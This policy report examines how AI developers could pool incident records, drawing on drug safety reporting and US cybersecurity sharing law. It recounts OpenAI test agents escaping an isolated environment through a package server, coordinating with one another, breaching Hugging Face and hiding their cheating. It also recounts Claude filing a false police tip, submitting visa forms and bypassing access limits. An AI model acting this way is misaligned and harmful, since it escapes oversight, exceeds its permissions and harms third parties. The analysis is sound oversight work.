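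The internal documents became public as exhibits in a lawsuit against Bayer, so they may be incomplete. But the FDA held the same reports and could have made the same comparison. At the time, the law barred it from using drug companies' fees to monitor medicines after approval, and its rules required companies to report reactions without making clear who had to act on them. Psaty and colleagues concluded that an independent group should analyze the reports, because a company's commercial interests may bias its judgment of its own product.

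Bayer was able to compare its product with a rival's because the records were in one place, but it kept the result to itself. Pooling records therefore does not ensure that problems are disclosed. In an AI pool, the first to discover that a model is unusually dangerous may well be the developer that sells it. The intermediary should therefore run such comparisons itself and send the results to every member without being asked.

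### How much goes unreported

Most suspected side effects never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found through intensive searches with those recorded in reporting systems. The median share missing from the reporting systems was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

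The share of reactions that goes unreported varies widely, so analysts cannot correct for it by scaling up all reports by the same factor. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the FDA's reports with the number of reactions expected from drug labels and published studies, and found that between about 0.01% and 44% of statin reactions had been reported, depending on the drug and the reaction.

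Publicity accounts for some of this. *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan, 2008) estimated how many Americans had been hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis while taking statins, and compared this with the number of cases reported to the FDA. The FDA received reports of an estimated 14.8% of cerivastatin cases before a warning letter about the drug went out to doctors, and 35.0% afterward. That change alone would multiply the number of reports by 2.4, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

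Across the whole period, the FDA received an estimated 31.2% of cerivastatin cases but only 9.9% of cases involving the other statins. The reports therefore exaggerate cerivastatin's lead about threefold, and correcting for this lowers the figure of 65 to about 20. The correction is crude because the two studies count cases differently. A separate study that followed patients directly put the excess at about 50 times, but it rested on six cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 145. Any of these estimates would have justified withdrawing the drug. But a twofold or threefold difference between products, which one might expect between two careful AI developers, could come entirely from differences in reporting.

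The databases also don't show how many people used the product. The FDA tells users that they can't use its database to calculate how often an event occurs. Researchers could compare the statins only because they had separate prescription figures.

### Comparing AI models

A common database for AI could use the same ratio, provided the developers sorted failures into the same categories. In the device database, manufacturers of very different products choose from one list of problems. For June to October 2026, openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 250,506 reports of wrong or imprecise readings and 26,996 of pumping that stopped. These categories describe what went wrong without requiring anyone to settle why. An AI list could similarly include "agent sent money without permission" and leave the cause to a separate field, where developers are more likely to disagree.

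Broad categories hide a lot of detail, though. The same counts include 10,231 reports of a "computer software problem", which could mean almost any software fault. Another 13,293 reports carry a code meaning that no suitable category existed. AI developers would need to add categories as new failures appeared and recode old reports to match. Otherwise, the reports in a new category would look like a sudden rise in danger.

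Even perfect categories wouldn't show which model was safer unless developers also disclosed usage. Suppose two companies' agents can make payments:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of unauthorized payments | 60 | 20 |
| Reports of any kind | 3,000 | 400 |
| Share of reports about payments | 2% | 5% |
| Sessions in which the agent could pay | 300 million | 200 million |
| Reported cases per million such sessions | 0.2 | 0.1 |

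Y looks two and a half times as bad as X by share of reports, but half as bad by reported cases per session. The share still helps Y's developer see that payments are an unusually large part of the model's reported problems, but a bank choosing between the two models needs the per-session rate in the last row.

Usage figures would have to count only sessions in which the type of incident being measured could occur. If a rate of misdirected payments included sessions in which a model drafted a birthday greeting, a company with many casual users would look safer. Drug regulators can get prescription figures from outside the manufacturer, but often only the developer of an AI service knows how many sessions allowed payments, and it may regard the number as a commercial secret. It could give the number to an intermediary that published only the rate, though someone would need to audit the count.

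AI developers have better ways than drug companies to find unreported failures, because their systems can log what an agent does. They could use automated monitors to search these logs for unauthorized payments, for example, instead of waiting for complaints. If they relied on voluntary reports, experience with drug reporting suggests they would miss most failures and couldn't easily tell how many they had missed.

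### A product that changes every few months

Reports about a cholesterol pill can accumulate over ten years because its active ingredient stays the same, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Suppose a certain failure produces one report every two months and each model stays on sale for four months. Each model collects two reports, which is below the usual minimum of three for a signal, so no model triggers one even though the failure produces 12 reports across six models in two years.

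If analysts combine reports on successive models, they might blame the current one for a fault that its developer has already fixed. They need to be able to group reports both by exact version and by model family. A product name isn't enough, for much the same reason that "Acidex" isn't. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the name customers see, and a service may send different requests to different models. The developer would usually have to supply these details, because the customer can't see them.

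Frequent model replacement also distorts comparisons over time. Reports about a drug often rise just after launch and then decline. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists this pattern among the known biases in the FDA's data. If the same happens with AI, a model that is replaced after four months may be withdrawn before its reports decline. Comparing its latest month with that of an older model that businesses still use would then make the newer model look worse than it is. Comparing both models at the same point after launch, such as the second month, would be fairer.

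AI developers have a considerable advantage over drug companies when investigating a report because they can try to reproduce the failure. A doctor can't safely give a patient the drug again to see whether it causes muscle breakdown again. A developer can run the same request a hundred times, and if the model makes the unauthorized payment in seven of those runs, the fault is confirmed. The developer can then run the request on the next model to see whether the fault remains. But this is possible only if the developer has kept the old model and a record of the tools, instructions and web pages the agent was working with. A reporting rule for AI could require developers to preserve these for a fixed period after an incident.

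## AI incident records and the laws that require reports

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's common database of drug reports. Volunteers and software compile public collections of AI incidents, mostly from news stories. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to report incidents to government offices, but other developers don't normally see those reports. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of things their models had done without permission. Those accounts give some idea of what a shared record would contain and whether a competitor could have used it in time.

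### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, has recorded more than 1,000 incidents since 2020. Anyone can submit one, usually as a link to a news story, and editors group stories about the same event under one number. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a larger monitor with thousands of entries. It uses software to find news stories about AI incidents and "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

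One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes an experiment in which emotion-like states inside a Claude model led to blackmail and cheating in simulations. According to the entry's AI-written summary, no real-world harm occurred. A count that includes such entries mixes laboratory findings with actual events, and a company that publishes its experiments adds to its own total.

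A bigger weakness is that journalists can only report what somebody has noticed. During tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models got into the systems of three outside organizations. Forkast reports that two of the three had detected nothing until Anthropic told them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems that month, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. An editor working from that first announcement could not have filed the event under OpenAI. News stories also omit the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them, and drug reports have the same gap.

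Developers' logs are much better evidence, but someone has to search them. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this first search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

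### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the potential for a single event to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
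- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and defines a critical safety incident similarly. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act doesn't specify how many days developers have to report incidents, but a voluntary code of practice does, and most leading developers have signed its safety chapter.

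| | Report goes to | Deadline | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymized totals, once a year from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's yearly report |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, from 2 days (disrupted critical infrastructure) to 15 (serious harm to health or property) | Nothing routinely, since officials must protect trade secrets |

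Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with several clients might see the same failure at two of them, but would presumably have to keep each client's information confidential.

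The reporting laws do not give a developer access to a rival's reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. Its emergency office may share them with other parts of government but has no duty to warn other companies. The yearly totals will probably be of little use to engineers. If California published only that it had received three reports in a year, a developer would learn nothing it could test on its own model.

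The reports also contain little information. California's form must include the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. That may be enough for an official to decide whether to call the company, but an engineer would also need to know the cause.

### The White House accord and the October mandate

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord does not require the companies to share incidents with one another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. The companies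 also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could discuss incidents at those meetings but have not promised to.

The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) calls it deliberately light-touch in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The standards its signatories agree on could still include a common format for incident records.

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some of them also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Amazon and Microsoft but not Nvidia or xAI. The accord's meetings might therefore be a way to reach xAI.

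Ten days after the signing, the administration's AI task force went further and declared that companies must notify it of security incidents involving their models and fix them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the requirement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force described the requirement as a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The reported terms do not provide for sharing notifications with other developers.

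### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a cybersecurity test. OpenAI gave AI agents a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which they had to find and exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could download software packages from an internal server, and they found ways to use that server to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

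OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it give the dates:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
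| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using the server as a message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After the server fails, staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it. They take it offline and later rebuild it |
| July 6–7 | OpenAI tells the server software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, then resumes its cybersecurity tests |
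| July 8 | Agents get out again through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, looking for answers to their tasks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the tests down |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match |
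| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of its code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI found several causes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, and some followed instructions from other agents even after questioning, in their written reasoning, whether the action was authorized. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. In later tests, restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made attacks on infrastructure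 more than 100 times rarer in some cases. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they weren't running during these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Staff had seen the message board in late May and again on June 27, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know it existed or understand what it meant. The company had not passed this information on internally, so it would have had none to share through a system for exchanging incident records with other companies.

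### The false police tip

On October 9 Anthropic reported a different set of actions, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered them all much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

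In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Claude filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

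Claude sent the tip on July 18. The website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

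A faster legal deadline could therefore have shortened the delay by about a week at most. The same was true of another case that surfaced that week. Aydogan reports that a Claude model submitted one visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8, and the department processed none of the applications.

### Would the laws have covered these events?

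The police tip falls far below the threshold of any of these laws. Nobody was hurt, and Claude did not deceive its developer. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and training it may not have taken enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model in California.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify under SB 53. It caused no death or injury, so only the deception clause could apply. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own records to hide their cheating. The test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that hiding a stolen test answer doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Because California keeps reports confidential, outsiders might not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

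The EU code fits better because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was never for sale.

All these deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach publicly one day after linking it to its agents, well within the five days that the EU code allows for reporting such a breach. But the valuable warnings came in May and June, when no one at OpenAI thought there was an incident to report.

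### What a shared record would hold

| Field | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5, a public model |
| Task | Exploit software flaws to find a hidden answer | Invent and perform tasks on random web pages |
| Intended access | No internet, but a shared package server | The live internet |
| Safeguards in place | Product safeguards and reasoning monitors off | Written instructions, with no rule about forms |
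| First event | May 12 (first note to other agents) | July 18 |
| First time staff saw a sign | Late May | September 28 |
| Affected party told | July 20 | October 7 |
| How staff found it | Security alerts, then comparing credentials with the victim | Searching test logs |
| Effect | 41 servers entered, private code copied | One false tip, marked as spam |
| Likely causes | Impossible tasks, a shared server, agents obeying other agents | A gap in the instructions, and a habit of finishing the task |
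| Repair | Stronger isolation, monitors that alert staff, training to stop safely | Live internet off for internal tests, changes to training |
| Comparable runs | How many agents could reach the server | How many runs came to a page with a form |

A reader needs the separate dates to tell whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to disclose it. Even a simple field such as duration needs a definition. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its wording because the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half.

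A record should also describe how the model appeared to understand its situation. In one of Anthropic's July cases, Claude considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the system date of 2026 as a sign of a staged environment (Virtualization Review, 2026). A developer could easily test its own model for the same mistake.

Another field would name whoever built the test. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests from the same outside partner. In the partner's setup, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Any other developer using that partner would want to know this immediately, and the information has nothing to do with how Claude was trained.

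### What another developer could have done with it

OpenAI's public statement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Within six days Anthropic had found three break-ins and was notifying the organizations affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also disclosed an incident of its own in the following weeks. OpenAI's technical report came out more than a month after its first statement, so a short, early warning was enough for Anthropic to start a useful search.

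Anthropic's incidents also had a different cause from OpenAI's. A partner had mistakenly left internet access open to Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's models broke out through a flaw in a package server. If OpenAI had filed its case under "flaw in package server", Anthropic might have checked its own package servers, found them sound and stopped there. A broader label, such as "agent reached the internet from a test meant to be isolated", covers both cases.

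Nobody can check what an earlier warning would have changed. Suppose OpenAI had told other developers in two sentences on June 27 that agents in an isolated test were using a package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, and that they should check whether their own agents could do the same. They would have had 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A competitor could have searched its server for files written by agents, stopped agents from writing to it, and checked its test logs for outside web addresses. Anthropic would probably have found its own break-ins about three weeks sooner. But its January incident would already have been five months old, and the warning would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

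The agents kept looking for ways out and told one another what they found. That fact was more useful than a warning about the software flaw alone. OpenAI warned JFrog about the flaw on July 6, and two days later the agents got out through another one.

Hugging Face needed the warning most, but a pool open only to frontier developers would have excluded the company. On May 26, agents in a separate OpenAI training run used other people's exposed credentials to create files and a small application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, if someone had noticed and told Hugging Face, its security staff would have had six weeks to investigate how agents were obtaining working credentials.

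In the police tip case, there was nothing to share before September 28. A private notice that day would have reached other developers 11 days before the public report, a small benefit for an event that did so little damage. In that time, they could have searched for forms their own agents had submitted. They could also have built a copy of a tip page that didn't send its forms anywhere, run their agents on it a few hundred times, and counted how often an agent pressed the submit button.

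Catching the first visa application in May would have helped far more. It would have shown that a rule against destructive submissions doesn't stop a model from submitting an ordinary form. Anthropic might then have banned form submissions outright before Claude reached the police website in July or sent the other 19 applications in August, provided the tests were similar enough for one rule to cover them. Anthropic would have been the first company to benefit, and it would have needed better monitoring rather than a pool to catch the application.

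### When sharing could trigger a duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and SB 53 could have that effect. Its 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, and a message to competitors about a possible loss of control would be dated proof of discovery. A cautious lawyer would tell the engineers to send nothing until they were sure, so competitors might not hear about the problem for weeks.

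The Forum also argues that vague definitions would flood officials with trivial reports, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if those reports must contain a finished investigation. A law can solve the second problem fairly simply by setting an early deadline for a brief notice and a later one for the analysis, as the EU code does. OpenAI, for example, needed about a day after the July 19 alert to establish that its agents were probably involved, and five more weeks to publish a full explanation.

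But a private channel can also keep an incident from the public, including the people it affected. The police department, the State Department and Hugging Face all had a claim to know what had happened to their systems, and none of them belongs to the Forum. If Anthropic had told only the Forum's members about the false tip, it could truthfully have said that it had shared the incident, but the tip would still be in police records.

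Companies also have reason to prefer a private channel because incidents can embarrass them. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have triggered a faster response. A month later, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A company would be unlikely to volunteer that kind of detail to anyone, and a confidential pool would give it another place to submit a milder account.

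Publishing an incident report can also limit how much detail it contains. Anthropic left the affected organizations out of its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. It could have given other developers a fuller version in confidence. The public and private reports would then serve different purposes, as hospitals' device reports and confidential error analyses do.

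Lawmakers could make the duty to report depend only on the incident itself. Telling the pool about an incident would not start a reporting deadline or count as the required report, and the company would separately have to notify anyone whose systems its model had entered. Engineers could then send the pool a tentative warning without first determining whether the incident met a legal definition.

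Events can be difficult to classify because their category can change. On June 27 OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing an internal server, which looked like a near miss. Two weeks later the same test led to a break-in at another company. NASA's aviation system deals with this problem by not protecting reports of accidents and crimes. An AI pool would need a similar limit, which would keep the June warning confidential but not the July break-in. Otherwise a company could protect itself from the consequences of a growing problem by telling its rivals about it early.

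## The US cybersecurity information-sharing law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competing companies tell one another how hackers are attacking them and shields them from antitrust claims and other lawsuits for doing so. It is the model for the July 2026 bill that would protect AI developers who collaborate on security. Its first ten years give some idea of how much sharing such protection produces.

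### Why a policy statement wasn't enough

If hackers probe a bank's network from a particular server, other banks want to know the server's address so they can block it. But some companies hesitated to share such details because their lawyers had told them that sharing information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. Antitrust was one of several legal risks that industry complained about, according to a law firm's alert, *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014). Companies also had a second reason to stress the legal obstacles, because they wanted the government to help them share information instead of imposing detailed security rules.

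On April 10, 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said jointly that antitrust shouldn't be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies reasoned that details of attacks are highly technical and very different from prices or production plans, which competitors could use to collude. They also reasoned that sharing attack details can lower costs for consumers. Bill Baer, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, called the question an "antitrust no-brainer", according to The National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC Opine on Information Sharing*.

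The statement described only how two agencies intended to use their own powers. As Just Security points out, it gave companies no protection against state antitrust laws or private lawsuits. Private plaintiffs who believe that an agreement between competitors has harmed them can sue for three times their losses. The statement also left companies' liability under privacy laws unchanged, as Braverman noted in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014). It offered no safe harbor, a rule that protects defined conduct from liability, and the prospect of getting one was a main reason companies had supported legislation, according to Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

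Congress passed the Act 20 months later, in December 2015. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, but it made the law far clearer. That clarity can matter a lot, since a cautious company lawyer may well advise against something that is only probably legal.

### What the Act protects

The Act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify things such as:

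- an attacker's attempts to gather technical information about a network
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the harm done by an attack, including a description of what the attacker took

A "defensive measure", such as a firewall rule, is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems, so the Act doesn't authorize companies to hack back.

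Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing or receiving the indicator, but customers can still sue over the attack itself, for example if poor security exposed their data. Information that companies send the government is also exempt from public-records requests and keeps any legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains. Officials generally can't use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, which would appeal to AI developers worried that what they share with the pool could be used against them.

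The antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. It also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones, which an agency statement could not do. But the Act doesn't permit companies to fix prices, divide up markets, organize boycotts, or exchange price information, customer lists or plans for future competition. Two banks can share the address of a hostile server, and one can lend the other its engineers, but they can't agree on what to charge customers for fraud protection. A law with the same limits would probably let AI developers compare signs of copying but not agree to close a suspected copier's accounts.

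Nobody has to share anything under the Act, or do anything about a warning received.

### One indicator's route through the exchange

Companies can share indicators directly or through an industry body. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which collects members' reports and distributes warnings, often without naming the source. The federal government began encouraging these centers in 1998, and banks set up theirs in 1999, so competitors were sharing attack data well before the Act. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is much like an ISAC for a very small industry.

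The Department of Homeland Security also runs its own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, which it opened in 2016. Companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, and ISACs can join for free.

Suppose a hospital clerk opens a fake invoice and installs malicious software, which starts contacting an unfamiliar server every ten minutes. The hospital's security team records the server's address and the contact pattern in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. The team deletes the clerk's name, which other organizations don't need, but it can keep the email address the invoice came from because that is part of the attack.

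The hospital then sends the file to the exchange. Software checks it for personal information and passes anything that might be personal to a human reviewer. The exchange removes the hospital's name, adds a score that reflects the government's opinion of the indicator, and makes it available to participants within moments if nothing needs review. A bank's computers collect it automatically, and because the score is high enough under the bank's own rules, its firewall blocks the server. If a bank employee opens the same invoice an hour later, the malicious software can't contact its operators.

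The indicator is useful only until the attackers change servers, which might take them an afternoon. It may also be wrong. If the address belongs to a company that hosts thousands of websites, the bank will block all of them. The score is meant to reduce such mistakes, and each participant decides for itself what to block.

### Large numbers from very few contributors

The department's inspector general reviews the exchange every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

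| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

In 2024 The Record and other outlets reported that sharing had fallen by 93% from 2020 to 2022. The figure is correct but misleading about what companies were doing. Nearly all of the drop from 2021 to 2022 came from one federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million entries. The agency stopped over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

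The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading. Most of it came from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its own customers. The platform supplied 89% of the entries in the feed open to all participants and 83% of those in the feed for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million, still more than in 2023. The official total also adds the feeds together, and the platform put more than 4 million entries into each of the two main ones. These were presumably much the same entries, so the number of different indicators may have been closer to 5 million than 10 million.

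The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 150 in 2021, and was down to 105 by 2024. The large federal contributor's departure doesn't explain the first drop, which happened before it left.

There is less evidence on whether the indicators were useful. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving their quality over a period that included 2020, the exchange's busiest year. The inspectors' report, quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, described the information as "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For the 2025 report, the inspectors sought the views of 135 participants and heard from ten, all private organizations. Those they interviewed found the exchange useful, but organizations that had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

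Officials told the inspectors that participants could handle the volume but had trouble identifying what was relevant to their own industry. A water utility has little use for information about an attack that works only on cash machines, and some security equipment can store only a limited number of indicators. An AI pool could label each jailbreak with the models it worked on and when it worked, so that a developer could decide what to test first.

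The exchange did better on privacy. Officials reported no cases of it sharing irrelevant personal information, and GAO, Congress's audit office, found that federal agencies had written the privacy guidelines the Act required. But removing personal details from server addresses is much easier than removing them from chatbot conversations, so AI developers shouldn't expect an automatic check to work as well for them.

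These figures don't measure how many attacks the exchange prevented. That would be hard to count, because when a firewall blocks a server, nobody can see what the attacker would have done next. The department gave critical-infrastructure companies 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures in 2023 but none in 2024, because it had decided that using classified indicators cost more than any successes justified. The open exchange costs about $1 million a month to run.

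### What the law permitted and what firms did

The Act's protections were the same in 2024 as in 2020, yet the numbers of federal and nonfederal participants each fell by 65%. Federal agencies have no reason to fear an antitrust suit for sending a server's address to one another. Legal risk therefore can't be the main explanation for the decline. The inspectors blamed poor recruitment by the agency that runs the exchange. Officials also mentioned a lack of money, security products that didn't support the standard format, and reluctance to reveal incidents.

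The decline shows that a government can remove the legal obstacles, build a free channel and still attract few contributors. Companies may not have shared less overall, since the exchange's figures exclude direct messages between companies and what ISACs send their members. They may have found a smaller group more useful.

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and stayed lapsed until November 12. Companies went on sharing without its protection for those six weeks but had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share attack data, said a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing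 more, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

That is one person's impression, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law. They also had ten years before the lapse to set up sharing channels and get used to them. The lapse is therefore better evidence of whether established sharing can survive without legal protection than of whether it would have started without it. AI developers are at an earlier stage of sharing, when Daniel thinks uncertainty does more harm.

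### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress has since kept the Act alive with short extensions attached to spending bills:

| Expired or due to expire | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Lapsed until November 12 |
| January 30, 2026 | Lapsed until February 3 |
| September 30, 2026 | Extended in advance to December 11 |
| December 11, 2026 | No further extension reported by late November |

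The latest extension came in a stopgap bill, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Few people in Congress seem to object to the Act itself, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal without a ban on government pressure over online speech. His complaint is about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the exchange and has the same initials as the Act.

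Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the Act for ten years as part of the annual defense bill. The House version includes such a renewal and the Senate version doesn't, according to Starks' *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). As of November 23, the Act was still due to expire on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A law protecting AI developers could get caught in the same kind of unrelated dispute. If that law had an expiry date, a pool would need rules for what members may do with one another's material after the protection ends.

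### The planned AI sharing center

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure industries such as power and banking. In a 2026 ProMarket article, Madhavi Singh still described it as a plan, and it doesn't appear to have opened since.

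The White House launched a related project in July 2026. It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share software flaws that AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But it isn't designed for developers to warn one another that a model has learned to hide its mistakes or that a jailbreak works on all their models.

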